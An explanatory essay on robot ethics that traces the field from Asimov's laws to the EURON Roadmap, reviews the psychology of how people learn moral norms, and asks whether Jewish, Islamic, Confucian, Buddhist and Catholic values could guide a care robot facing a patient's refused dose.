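# Robot ethics: can values from religion, culture and law guide a robot's decisions?

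## What is robot ethics, and where did it come from?

Robot ethics, which many writers call roboethics, is the study of right and wrong in the making, use and behaviour of robots. Like medical ethics and business ethics, it is a branch of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular areas of life. Some of its questions concern people, such as whether a care home should leave its residents in the company of machines, or who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Others concern the machine, especially whether engineers can build moral values into how it chooses what to do. Novelists wrote about this last question long before robot ethics became an academic field.

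### The basic vocabulary

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects its actions using a program or a learned model, and acts physically. Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*, emphasise that a robot has a body and must deal with real objects, whereas most artificial agents are software that operates online or in a simulation. Engineers call a robot's working cycle "sense-plan-act". Cameras or laser scanners collect data, software chooses an action that serves a goal, motors carry it out, and the sensors then register the changed scene. Each stage can go wrong. For example, the colours a camera records shift with the light, and a laser scanner has trouble detecting transparent objects. A robot acts on its own reading of a situation, so a misreading can cause a wrong moral decision as easily as a navigation error. A chatbot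 on a phone is not a robot by this definition, though a robot may run the same kind of model.

A care robot might face a moral decision when it brings a prescribed dose on schedule and the patient, a competent adult, refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal and leave, remind the patient again now or in an hour, or tell a nurse. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a simple version of this situation into a humanoid robot called Nao and described the work in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They saw three duties at stake: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that may come from going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy, meaning their right to decide about their own treatment. Reminding the patient too often or calling the nurse too early violates that autonomy, while waiting too long may harm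 the patient's health. The right choice probably depends on what the drug is for and why the patient refused, which the case doesn't specify.

A value is something that people hold to be good or important, such as life, honesty or autonomy. Values alone are too general to give much guidance to someone at a bedside with a pill. A norm is more definite because it applies a value to a kind of situation, as a requirement, a permission or a prohibition. For example, "Do not press a competent adult who has refused treatment" is a norm based on autonomy, and "Report a missed dose" is a norm that serves health. Both can apply to the same nurse at the same time. A moral code is a set of norms that a group has put into explicit words, and codification is the process of turning what people do into such a text. Much of morality is never codified. An experienced nurse can often see from a patient's face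 when to drop the subject, without a written rule to cite. Bartneck and colleagues use "morality" for the whole body of rules, values and norms that guide people's actions, or ought to, and "ethics" for the theory of morality.

Morality overlaps with law, but legal rules are made by legislatures or courts and enforced by officials. A moral norm needs no such origin or enforcement, and it can condemn things that the law allows. The same textbook warns against drawing the line too sharply. Many legal rules, such as those against pollution, are also moral norms, and companies often follow ethical standards that no statute imposes, for fear of damage to their reputation or share price. In many countries the law lets a competent adult refuse medicine, but few laws, if any, settle whether a fourth reminder to take it amounts to nagging.

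Robot ethics also differs from safety engineering, which aims to keep a machine from hurting anyone through a fault or an accident. For example, a robot's arm might stop when it touches a person, or its drawer might be built so that it cannot release the wrong pill. A robot could pass every safety test and still face moral decisions. The Andersons imagine a robot in a care home where two residents want the television remote at the same time to watch different programmes. It gives the remote to one woman because the other watched her favourite the day before. The robot has to decide what is fair, even though nobody is in danger.

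### From Asimov's laws to the EURON Roadmap

The first robots were characters in a 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (Capurro, 2011, *The Quest for Roboethics*). By 1940 the robot that destroys its maker had become a stock plot, and Isaac Asimov, a 20-year-old science fiction fan, was tired of it. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) describes how he began to write about robots as the products of engineers, with safeguards imprinted on their brains from the moment of construction. Asimov first set out these safeguards as the Three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to harm a person, or to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to "obey the orders given it by human beings", unless those orders "would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to "protect its own existence", but only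 where this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law". Asimov later added Law Zero, which forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole or to let it come to harm. The laws are ranked, so a higher law always overrides a lower one, and Asimov wrote stories about the ways such a ranking fails.

Waldrop, a science writer, wanted to take the idea out of fiction. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about which values those are. He suggested that the world might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The term is now used for the attempt to make machines themselves behave ethically, whereas computer ethics deals mostly with what people do with computers.

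Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist from Genoa, Italy, coined the other name, "roboethics", in 2002. He officially proposed it at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. Until then, the word had appeared in no encyclopedia and nowhere on Google, according to Veruggio and Operto (2010) in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*. Veruggio's School of Robotics organised the meeting with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a pontifical institute of theology in Rome, so a religious institution was involved from the start (Scuola di Robotica, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica*, 2004). Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists attended alongside the engineers.

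One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, sorted the roboticists she heard there by their attitude to ethics. Some thought their work was purely technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. A second group cared about short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions and helps old people, and a third worried about long-term ones, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Veruggio (2005) reported this scheme in *The Birth of Roboethics* but cautioned that the second group's ideas of "good" and "bad" were the present values of industrialised countries. To address this, he planned a follow-up project that would survey the main ethical outlooks of different cultures and religions and then produce a "Rosetta Stone" of guidelines adjusted to each of them.

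Meanwhile, American computer scientists and philosophers were asking how machines themselves might reason ethically. In the autumn of 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. In the published abstract, its organisers complained that earlier research had dealt with how people use technology, and occasionally with how people ought to treat machines, but had always assumed that only humans reason ethically. They wanted to add "an ethical dimension to at least some machines", and thought that its absence might lie at the root of all fear of machine intelligence, a large claim for which the abstract offers no evidence. The programme was broad, and the contents list from AAAI (2005) includes papers on Asimov's laws, on a mobile robot that follows utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences),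 on ethics as a system of duties, and on "top-down" and "bottom-up" methods. Engineers still argue in much the same terms about whether to give a machine stated principles (top-down) or let it learn from cases, judgments or behaviour (bottom-up).

Veruggio's follow-up project took place in Genoa in February and March 2006, with funding from EURON, the European Robotics Research Network. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting report, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. Veruggio describes it as a first, incomplete classification of the moral problems in each branch of robotics, looking about ten years ahead. He said explicitly that it was not a declaration of principles, but he hoped it would be useful across cultural and religious differences.

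The Roadmap covers the human ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, and sets aside the robot's own "artificial ethics". Its contributors knew of papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions, but they considered consciousness, free will and emotion in robots premature topics, and military robots and implants in the human body urgent ones. Views also differed on what robots are. Veruggio lists four: that robots are nothing but machines, that as human creations they have an ethical dimension built in, that they can be moral agents even without minds, and that they are a new species which will surpass people morally. He added that unless roboethics first takes root in society, the basis for putting an artificial ethics into a robot's control system will be missing. In the same year, *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) defined the whole field as "the applied ethics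 that should inspire the design, manufacturing and use of robots".

Postponing these questions was sensible in 2006, because very few robots then made decisions that a moral value could have guided. But the ten years ended in 2016, and the reasons for postponement were never the same for every question. It may still be too early to ask whether a robot could have free will, but whether a care robot should take a refusal as final is an ordinary design problem for anyone who builds one, and the Andersons had already faced it.

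### The narrow definition

Unlike Veruggio, many people would define robot ethics narrowly, as the moral values that guide what robots do. This definition leaves out the designers and owners whom the Roadmap put first. Capurro points out that debates sometimes blur or leave implicit the difference between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically.

People use "a doctor's ethics" to mean the values that guide the doctor, so it seems natural to speak of a robot's ethics in the same way. Asimov's laws, the one piece of robot ethics that nearly everybody has heard of, are a set of such guides. The Andersons give a practical argument for guiding robots by principles in Scientific American. No programmer can foresee every situation a robot will meet, and forbidding it to do anything that might raise a moral concern would prevent much of the good it could do. But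 a robot can apply a principle to new cases. For example, a robot with a principle for sharing the television remote might apply it to a new book that two residents both want to read. It could also cite the principle when someone asks it to justify itself.

The narrow definition also makes the job look manageable. People already have many values in their religions, cultural customs and laws. If robot ethics is a set of values that guide a machine, it may seem that somebody only has to load these existing values into it.

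### Four steps from a practice to a machine

Transfer means carrying a human value into what a robot does. It normally takes four steps, so "loading" is a misleading description. The example of the refused dose can illustrate each step.

1. There is a human practice. Nurses, patients and families already deal with refusals, mostly by habit and tact, and they do not all do it in the same way.
2. Somebody puts the practice into a written code. The code may contain a sentence about respecting the decisions of competent patients and another about protecting them from harm.
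3. Engineers turn the code into a form that a machine can use. The Andersons' robot needed figures from an overseer, typically a physician: the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to arrive, and likewise for the expected benefit.
4. The robot behaves in the world. It walks to the right patient, speaks, waits, and perhaps sends the overseer an e-mail.

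Before a machine-usable rule can guide a robot's behaviour, something has to connect the rule's symbols to what the sensors pick up. Bartneck and colleagues call this problem symbol grounding, and people rarely notice it in themselves. Their example is a robot that writes speeding tickets. Its rule is that if a driver is speeding, the robot has an obligation to issue a ticket. To apply it, the robot needs only a number plate and a yes or no on speeding, and instruments can supply both. "The patient refuses" is much harder to ground, because someone who turns away or mumbles "later" may be refusing, may be half asleep, or may not have heard.

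Not every robot goes through all four steps. If the robot runs on a language model, engineers can give it rules in ordinary English, so the written code is also the form the machine uses. Learning methods may skip the two middle steps. The Andersons mention a proposal by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki to mine the web for what people have found acceptable and answer new questions from the statistics. They also mention Marcello Guarini's proposal to train neural networks on existing cases. With either method, nobody has to write the norm down. The Andersons instead used learning to extract an explicit principle from cases that people had already judged, which they then programmed into the robot.

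Training a robot without a written code is appealing where the practice is mostly tact, which codes tend to miss. But it leaves a hospital without a written rule about, say, refusals that it could read and object to before any robot enters a ward. Veruggio (2010) had already warned in *Roboethics* that when personal robots learn, people are limited in how well they can explain, predict and control what the robots do.

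## How do people acquire moral values and turn them into codes?

Most people hold moral values years before they read a moral code. Psychologists disagree about where these values come from. Some think that children work out what is wrong by reasoning about their own experience, others that evolution made some moral values innate, and others that children learn norms from the people around them. Written codes cover only part of what a well-brought-up person knows about right and wrong.

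### Reasoning about harm and rules

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, began studying moral reasoning at the University of Chicago in 1958. He told young people stories about a moral conflict and asked what the character should do. In the best-known story, a man called Heinz has a dying wife, and only one drug would save her. The druggist charges $2,000, ten times what he paid, and Heinz has raised only about half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, regardless of whether they approved of the theft, and sorted them into six stages. At the lowest stage, someone might say that Heinz should not steal because he will go to prison. At the middle stages, people appeal to what a good husband would do or to the need for law, and at the highest they appeal to universal principles.

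Kohlberg based his theory of moral stages on a sample of boys. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that his scoring favoured reasoning from principles over reasoning about relationships, and so put girls at a lower stage on average. Other researchers later challenged her analysis. Another concern is that the stages measure how people argue rather than how they act. A nurse who can't explain her moral reasoning well may still treat her patients well. Kohlberg held that moral reasoning was necessary for ethical behaviour but not sufficient.

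He also believed that children between about two and a half and six understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to get you punished". His student Elliot Turiel doubted this and designed a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. An experimenter tells a child about a familiar misdeed, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another town or country. Finally, the child explains why the act is wrong. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran many studies like this, with much the same result. By their fourth birthday, most children treated the two kinds of misdeed differently. They judged that hitting was wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurt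 somebody, but that chewing gum in class was wrong only if there was a rule against it.

This is strong evidence against Kohlberg's account of young children, but weaker evidence about what morality is, because nearly all the studies used playground offences. In 2007, Kelly and colleagues asked people about whipping and slavery, and the answers differed sharply from Turiel's pattern. Critics have disputed the study's methods, and the encyclopedia treats the question as open.

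Even so, a robot could use the distinction. If the manager of a care home says that residents may come to dinner in pyjamas, the robot can drop its rule about dress, but it should keep its rule against hitting residents even if the manager says it may hit them. A robot that stores both rules on one list of instructions cannot tell which one the manager has the authority to cancel.

Turiel thought that children work the distinction out for themselves. A child who sees someone pushed off the swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt, compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and concludes that people ought not to push each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* groups Turiel with Kohlberg because both thought that children neither inherit their moral views nor copy them from their parents. But "people ought not to push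 each other" doesn't follow from "it is better if nobody gets hurt", so the child must be using another premise or another kind of inference, and Turiel doesn't explain where it comes from.

### Intuition and moral grammar

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, thinks that this credits people with too much reasoning. He argued in 2001 that moral judgments usually come as quick intuitions, and that people reason mostly afterwards, to defend them. In earlier work with Koller and Dias, he had used stories meant to offend people without describing any harm, such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. The researchers asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt, and still found that some treated such acts as moral wrongs, poorer participants more often than richer ones. But Haidt had also asked whether the family should be stopped or punished, which doesn't separate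 moral offences from conventional ones. Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's, and their participants still gave the "moral" pattern of answers about many acts they called harmless.

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, describe a more direct test of intuition, which Wheatley and Haidt ran in 2005. They hypnotised people and told them to feel disgust when they saw an ordinary word, "take" or "often". Half of the participants then read stories containing the word, and the other half read nearly identical stories without it. Those who read the word judged wrongdoing more harshly, and a significant number of them found something morally questionable even in stories where nobody had done anything wrong. So a feeling can shift a moral verdict or even produce one. The experiment doesn't show how many everyday verdicts start this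 way, and Sripada and Stich mention brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene that suggests people also reach verdicts another way, perhaps through explicit reasoning.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that children learn rules from their parents, and that the rules backed by strong emotion come to seem independent of anyone's authority. He tested this with a story about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. Participants tended to think this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, as they did with hitting. Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 but also asked whether the guest's action affected anyone badly. Of the participants, 71% said that it affected the other diners, and these people were more likely to condemn it whatever the hosts said. Royzman and colleagues concluded that harm mattered here and disgust did not, and suggested that evolution may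 have built something like Asimov's First Law into people.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, has a more elaborate theory of what is built in. He compares moral judgment to grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge actions in a similar way. For example, most people say that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Most also say that he may not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously break an action down into its aim, its means and its side effects, and apply a rule against harming someone as a means. If he is right, the intuitions Haidt describes come from rules that engineers could try to write down. However, Greene attributes the same pair of judgments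 to the stronger emotion that pushing someone arouses, and a theory based on a few cases of killing would need much more development to cover actions such as nagging a patient.

### Learning norms from other people

Evolution can't have supplied every norm, because many norms differ between societies. Sripada and Stich point out that most societies prohibit killing and assault and encourage sharing, but the specific rules vary enormously. Children learn their own society's norms early. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues studied fairness in 15 small-scale societies, they found that much of the variation among adults was already present in children by the age of nine.

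Sripada and Stich propose that people are born with two linked mechanisms for learning and following norms. The first detects signs that a norm is in force and infers its content. The second stores the norm, detects violations, and makes people want to follow the norm for its own sake and punish anyone who breaks it. Sripada and Stich doubt that seeing punishment is the only cue to a norm, since children learn some rules they have never seen anyone break. Adults often tell children the rules. Carolyn Edwards found frequent explicit instruction, along with commands and threats, in records from a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and from a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York.

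Children may need much less than that. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested 48 three-year-olds from a German city. Each child saw an adult take some objects out of a bag and do something arbitrary with them, such as pushing one forward with a piece of wood. For a third of the children, the adult made eye contact and showed them the action. For another third, a stranger at a nearby table did it on purpose, and for the rest, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!" Nobody called it the right way to use the objects. Over four trials, a puppet then got much the same result by a different method, and observers recorded whether the child protested. A second experiment used junk from a rubbish bag, so that nothing suggested the objects had a proper use.

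The researchers found that three-year-olds inferred norms where no adult had indicated one, and protested when the puppet broke them. Some of these protests, such as "You should not do it this way!", clearly refer to a norm. But the researchers also counted "He does it differently!", which might only be an observation. Infants also seem to connect conformity with approval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found signs of surprise when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else, or accepted someone who didn't.

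Learners also choose whom to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes two biases that Henrich and others have proposed, towards copying the majority and towards copying successful, high-ranking people. A new nurse probably learns how to treat patients who refuse their pills by copying most of her ward's staff and the colleague everyone admires. This is a quick way to learn, but if the staff habitually bully patients into taking their pills, she will learn that too.

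Once people have learned norms, sanctions keep those norms in place, and people will pay to impose sanctions. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment in which Fehr and Gächter (2002) had 240 people play an investment game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 units but the investor got only 0.4 back. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 32 units. If one player kept his 20 units while the others invested everything, he ended with 44 and they had 24 each.

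In one version, players could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 away from somebody. The groups changed after every round and the players were anonymous, so a punisher could gain neither money nor reputation. Over six rounds, 84.3% of the players punished at least once and 34.3% did so five times or more. This is good evidence that people want to punish unfairness even when they gain nothing, at least among strangers playing for money, but it doesn't show that the wish is innate.

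Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that people learn much of their ability to think about norms. She thinks children start with general learning abilities, which many animals share, and develop the specific ability to think about norms through years of interaction with parents and other people. If she is right, people hand down the capacity to understand rules as well as the rules themselves. The evidence doesn't yet settle the matter, and Heyes offers her account to be tested against the older one, which treats more of this ability as inborn.

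### From custom to commandment to statute

The prohibition of killing has one of the longest written histories of any norm, but it must have started as custom. Sripada and Stich warn against stating it as "murder is wrong". "Murder" roughly means killing that isn't permitted, so everyone can accept the sentence while disagreeing about whom they may kill. In a society without writing, people follow shared habits about which killings are permitted. They may treat an enemy raider or a condemned man as an exception without ever listing the exceptions.

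The biblical commandment against killing is two words in Hebrew, *lo tirtzach*. The King James Bible translates them as "Thou shalt not kill". Many modern versions have "You shall not murder", which avoids condemning war and execution but again raises the question of what counts as murder. Exodus gives exceptions a little later. Someone who kills without planning to can flee to a place of refuge. A householder who kills a burglar at night is not guilty, but he is guilty if he does it after sunrise.

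The Indian Penal Code of 1860 needed many sections for the norm against killing. It defined culpable homicide by what the killer intended or knew, and specified which of these killings were murder. Five exceptions reduced murder to a lesser offence, including killing under "grave and sudden provocation" and killing in a sudden fight. Other sections provided complete defences, including for a child under seven and for someone who reasonably feared that an attacker would kill him. India replaced the Code in 2024 but kept most of this structure.

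Writing a norm down lets people teach it and hold strangers to it. But drafting a code also changes the norm, because the drafters have to decide things that custom had left vague. For example, if a statute excuses young children, its drafters have to set an exact age limit, such as seven, even though nobody's moral sense specifies one.

The drafters of the Indian code also included short worked examples. In one, a man who fires a loaded cannon into a crowd without any excuse and kills somebody is guilty of murder, even though he had no particular victim in mind. Such examples may suit the way people think. Sripada and Stich suggest that people might store norms partly as typical cases, such as stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new action by its similarity to them. They admit that this is speculation, but if it is right, a list of rules without cases represents people's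 norms poorly.

### Interpreters and what codes leave out

Somebody still has to decide what the words of a code cover. In 1961 the Supreme Court of India considered whether Kawas Nanavati, a naval officer, had killed under "grave and sudden provocation". After his wife told him about her affair, he took her and the children to a cinema, collected a revolver from his ship, and shot her lover about three hours after leaving home. The Indian Penal Code doesn't mention a reasonable man or a number of hours, but the court asked how a reasonable man from the same class of society would have reacted. It decided that Nanavati had had time to regain his self-control, and upheld his conviction for murder.

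Religious codes have interpreters too. The rabbis of the Talmud read the sunrise in the burglar law as a metaphor for how clear the burglar's intentions were, and Muslim jurists give opinions on cases that their texts don't cover. Professions use boards to interpret their codes. In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to balance acting in people's best interests against respecting their right to refuse treatment, but it doesn't specify how. If a complaint about a nurse is serious enough, a panel hears what happened and decides whether the nurse is fit to practise. Engineers could give a care robot the same rule, but no panel would review its decisions unless somebody set one up.

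Codes can be short because their readers already know a lot. Suppose a ward has the rule "Respect a competent patient's refusal". An experienced nurse knows that pharmacies sometimes switch brands, and that a patient who says "not that one" may only have noticed that today's tablet is a different colour. In that case, the nurse should explain the change, although the rule doesn't include this step.

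She also knows that the rule exists to give people control over their own treatment. If a colleague suggests hiding the crushed tablet in the patient's jam, she can see that this would defeat the rule's purpose. Someone who knew only the rule's wording would not see the problem, because the patient never refused the jam.

The skill of seeing when a rule applies is even harder to write down. Immanuel Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so people eventually have to use judgment, which they can practise but can't learn from instructions alone. For example, a nurse might notice that a patient has refused everything, including lunch, since a phone call from her daughter. The nurse would probably ask about the call before recording a refusal of treatment. The hospital could add a rule about upsetting phone calls, but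 it wouldn't help when a patient is upset about something else.

### Does a robot need a childhood?

One argument against giving robots values is that holding a value means caring about something, which takes more than storing a sentence. On this view, people come to care through childhood experience. Children are easily hurt, so they learn what pain is. They also depend on adults whose approval matters to them, and they feel guilty when they have hurt someone. A robot has no childhood, pain or guilt, so, the argument goes, whatever engineers put into it cannot be a value.

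Several of the theories above give this argument some support. In Turiel's account, a child understands a victim's pain through her own. Researchers often list guilt among the emotions that refine how people follow norms, and in Heyes's account, children need other people even to become able to grasp a rule. Some evidence also comes from psychopaths. James Blair found that they react abnormally to sad faces and have specific deficits in moral reasoning, and he proposed that children learn what counts as wrong from the sad faces of the people around them. But Nichols has argued that sad faces are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a norm, and Sripada and Stich find his critique convincing.

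How someone acquired a value need not settle whether it can guide their conduct. One nurse may respect refusals because her parents taught her never to bully anyone, and another because of a lecture on consent at nursing school. Both put the pill away when a competent patient says no, and the patient has no reason to ask how either nurse acquired the value. If Royzman and his colleagues are right, people got their most basic prohibition from evolution rather than childhood experience, yet few would conclude that they don't really hold it. So the fact that a value was there from the start, as in Asimov's robots, can't be enough to disqualify it.

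Engineers can also imitate some of what guilt does. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed in 2009 that a military robot should keep a "guilt" score, which rises when the robot causes more damage than it estimated. As the score passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons. The robot feels nothing, but this restriction helps prevent it from doing the same harm again, as guilt does in people.

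The reply refutes the claim that values can't guide a robot's conduct. The narrow definition of robot ethics requires only this guidance, so a robot can meet it without a childhood. Whether such a robot cares about anything, or deserves moral credit, is a separate question. But a childhood also gives people much of the background knowledge and judgment that codes leave out. A hospital hiring a nurse can assume she has most of this, so it checks only her training and references. Because it can't assume a robot has any of it, someone would have to test the robot on cases like the jam and the phone call before it worked with patients.

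## Can religious ethics guide a robot's decisions?

Religious scholars have argued for centuries about how to apply their codes, and the records of those arguments contain some of the background knowledge and judgment that a short code leaves out. Religion therefore looks like a promising source of values for a robot. But religions offer guidance in different forms, including ranked commandments, the purposes behind a law, the duties of a role, and general principles. Some are much easier to program than others.

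### Commandments and purposes

Jewish law is the easiest religious code to imagine as a program. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath, but the rabbis of the Talmud ruled that saving a life overrides the Sabbath and almost every other commandment. But a person must accept death rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual crimes. The rabbis also ruled on cases of doubt. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must dig through the rubble even if they don't know whether anyone is underneath, or whether he is still alive.

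Engineers could copy a ranking like this, and James McGrath and Ankur Gupta have proposed an ordered list of values for robots. The rabbis' ranking has an advantage over Asimov's because generations of scholars have worked through many of its hard cases. The rule about doubt is harder to transfer. A robot can never be certain that a patient with a headache isn't having a stroke, so if every possible danger counted, it would call an ambulance several times a day. Doctors and rabbis have a sense of which dangers are worth acting on, but someone would have to choose a probability threshold for a robot because the Talmud doesn't give one.

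Muslim jurists have also asked what the law is for. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, held that it protects five things: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Later jurists, such as al-Shatibi, developed this into a theory of the law's purposes, or *maqasid*. They graded these protections as necessities, needs or refinements, so a threat to someone's life outweighs a breach of good manners. A robot could check whether each planned action threatens any of the five purposes and estimate how serious the threat is.

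The purposes can conflict, though. A strong sedative may protect a patient's life while it clouds her intellect. Islamic jurists resolve such cases by drawing on the texts, analogies and earlier rulings, and they disagree about how far a purpose can override a text's wording. A robot given only the list of purposes would lack the method jurists use to apply them.

### Roles, suffering and self-cultivation

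In Confucian ethics, people's duties depend largely on their relationships. A son owes his father different things than he owes a friend. Qin Zhu, an engineering ethicist, and Tom Williams, a roboticist, have applied this idea to robots that talk. They and their colleagues argue that a robot should rebuke someone who gives it an unethical order, even if this is impolite, because a rebuke can help people reflect on their conduct and improve it. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to hide the crushed tablet in the patient's jam. The robot might answer that a good nurse doesn't trick her patients. This answer appeals to her role as well as to a rule against deception.

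A robot could store what each role requires and look it up once it knows who is speaking. It is harder to decide what role the robot itself has. It isn't a son or a friend, and it may not be a colleague either. A junior nurse might correct a senior one in private, but many nurses would think a machine should not correct them at all.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts from the Buddhist aim of relieving the suffering of all sentient beings. He argues that a machine needs ethical as well as technical excellence, and calls the combination "machine enlightenment". Engineers could give a robot a rough measure of suffering, such as patients' own pain ratings, but a robot that only minimised those ratings would sedate everyone. Buddhists trace suffering mainly to craving and attachment, which painkillers don't remove. They also expect people to spend many years overcoming greed, hatred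 and delusion. It is hard to say what this would mean for a robot, but its designers could start by examining their own greed before they decide what it should sell to patients.

### Catholic principles in the hands of engineers

Catholic social teaching is a set of principles about life in society that popes have developed since the late 19th century. One principle, subsidiarity, is to leave decisions to the smallest or most local group that can make them properly. In a hospital, this might mean that a robot's manufacturer lets the patient decide about her dose and the ward decide how often the robot gives reminders. Because the principles apply to almost anything, they suit designers but rarely settle what a robot should do next.

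In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) compared how experts and outsiders use these principles. They interviewed eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Everyone received a handout explaining six principles: the life and dignity of the human person; the call to family, community and participation; the option for the poor and vulnerable; solidarity; subsidiarity; and care of God's creation. They also received descriptions of 12 designs, seven for social media and five for language models. One was a recommendation system that explains its choices and lets users change them. For each principle, participants chose the designs they would use and explained why.

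The two groups mostly agreed. For example, six people in each thought an app that sends only essential notifications reflected care of God's creation. Wherever the groups differed by three or more people, more theologians than engineers chose the design. All eight theologians thought explaining recommendations respected human dignity, but only three engineers did. This was one of three statistically significant differences among 72 comparisons, and that many comparisons could produce a few by chance.

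The engineers and theologians tended to give the same reasons when these were on the handout, but the theologians also gave reasons that weren't. When discussing human dignity in social media, six theologians and one engineer mentioned that a design protected the user's agency. Conwill and colleagues concluded that the engineers understood the principles but had a narrower view of them than the theologians did.

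The study was small, covered one tradition, and recruited people by word of mouth. The task was also easier than real design work, because participants only had to match 12 designs that earlier researchers had created to fit Catholic teaching. None of the designs was for a robot. Still, the result suggests that if a company gives its engineers a page of religious principles, their work will roughly reflect what the page says.

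### The problem of right intention

In religious traditions, why someone acts also matters. Confucius complained that people in his day thought feeding their parents made them good children. People feed dogs and horses too, he said, so what is the difference without reverence? The Buddha identified karma with intention, and the Catholic Catechism teaches that giving to the poor becomes wrong if done out of vanity. As far as anyone can tell, a robot that brings an old man his soup has no reverence or generosity. If religious ethics requires the right intention, it seems a robot can't follow it.

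But intention often matters more to the merit of the person who acts than to the person who benefits. The medieval commentator Rashi, following an older rabbinic source, wrote that if someone drops a coin and a poor man finds it and lives on it, the person who dropped it is blessed, even though he didn't mean to give it. Similarly, the old man gets his soup whether or not the robot cares about him.

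Some religious acts are valid only if done with the right intention. Jews eat unleavened bread, called matzah, at Passover, and bakers must make the matzah for the ritual meal for the sake of the commandment. When bakers began to use machines in the 19th century, some rabbis objected, partly because a machine can't intend anything. Others answered that the person operating the machine could supply the intention, and many Jews now eat machine-made matzah.

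A nurse who sends a robot to bring a patient a pill might supply the intention in the same way. This works if she has decided what the robot will do. It is less convincing if the robot decides whether to remind the patient a third time, because the nurse may never have thought about that.

Intention can also determine whether an act is permissible. Catholic teaching allows a doctor to give a dying patient painkillers that may shorten her life, provided that the doctor aims to relieve her pain and not to kill her. If a robot plans by searching for actions that reach a stated goal, engineers can check that the patient's death is neither the goal nor a step towards it. They can't easily run this check on a language model, because its goals aren't usually stored in a form that people can read. The check also wouldn't show whether the robot acted out of love, which many believers would consider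 most important.

### The refused dose in two traditions

The Talmud discusses a case very similar to a refused dose. Adult Jews fast on Yom Kippur, but a sick person may need to eat. Rabbi Yannai held that the patient should eat if either she or the doctor says she needs food, even if the other disagrees. The patient's word is enough because "the heart knows its own bitterness", and the doctor's is enough because illness may have confused the patient.

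A care robot could apply this rule when a patient refuses medicine. If the physician has recorded that missing the dose is dangerous, the robot shouldn't treat the refusal as final and should tell a nurse at once. If the patient says the drug is making her heart race, the robot should take this just as seriously and report it too. If the drug is a mild sleeping pill and nobody suspects any danger, the rule about saving life doesn't apply, and the robot can accept her refusal.

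The rule doesn't settle whether anyone may force her to take a drug she needs. Jacob Emden, an 18th-century rabbi, allowed compulsion when a proven remedy could cure a dangerous illness. Moshe Feinstein, a leading 20th-century authority, warned that forcing treatment on a frightened patient could harm her. A robot's makers would have to choose between these views or, better, leave the question to the patient's own rabbi and doctors.

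Catholic teaching puts more weight on the patient's judgment. The Catechism expects people to take reasonable care of their health, but they may refuse treatment that is too burdensome, dangerous or out of proportion to its likely benefit. A competent patient makes this decision herself, and the U.S. bishops' directives for Catholic hospitals specify that she judges whether the burden is excessive. So the robot can't work out the answer from the physician's figures for harm and benefit. The pill may make her too sick to enjoy her grandchildren's visit, for example, and the robot would have to ask her to find out.

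Catholic teaching implies that a patient who refuses an easy and effective treatment without good reason is neglecting a duty. But the duty is the patient's, and it does not authorise a robot to enforce it.

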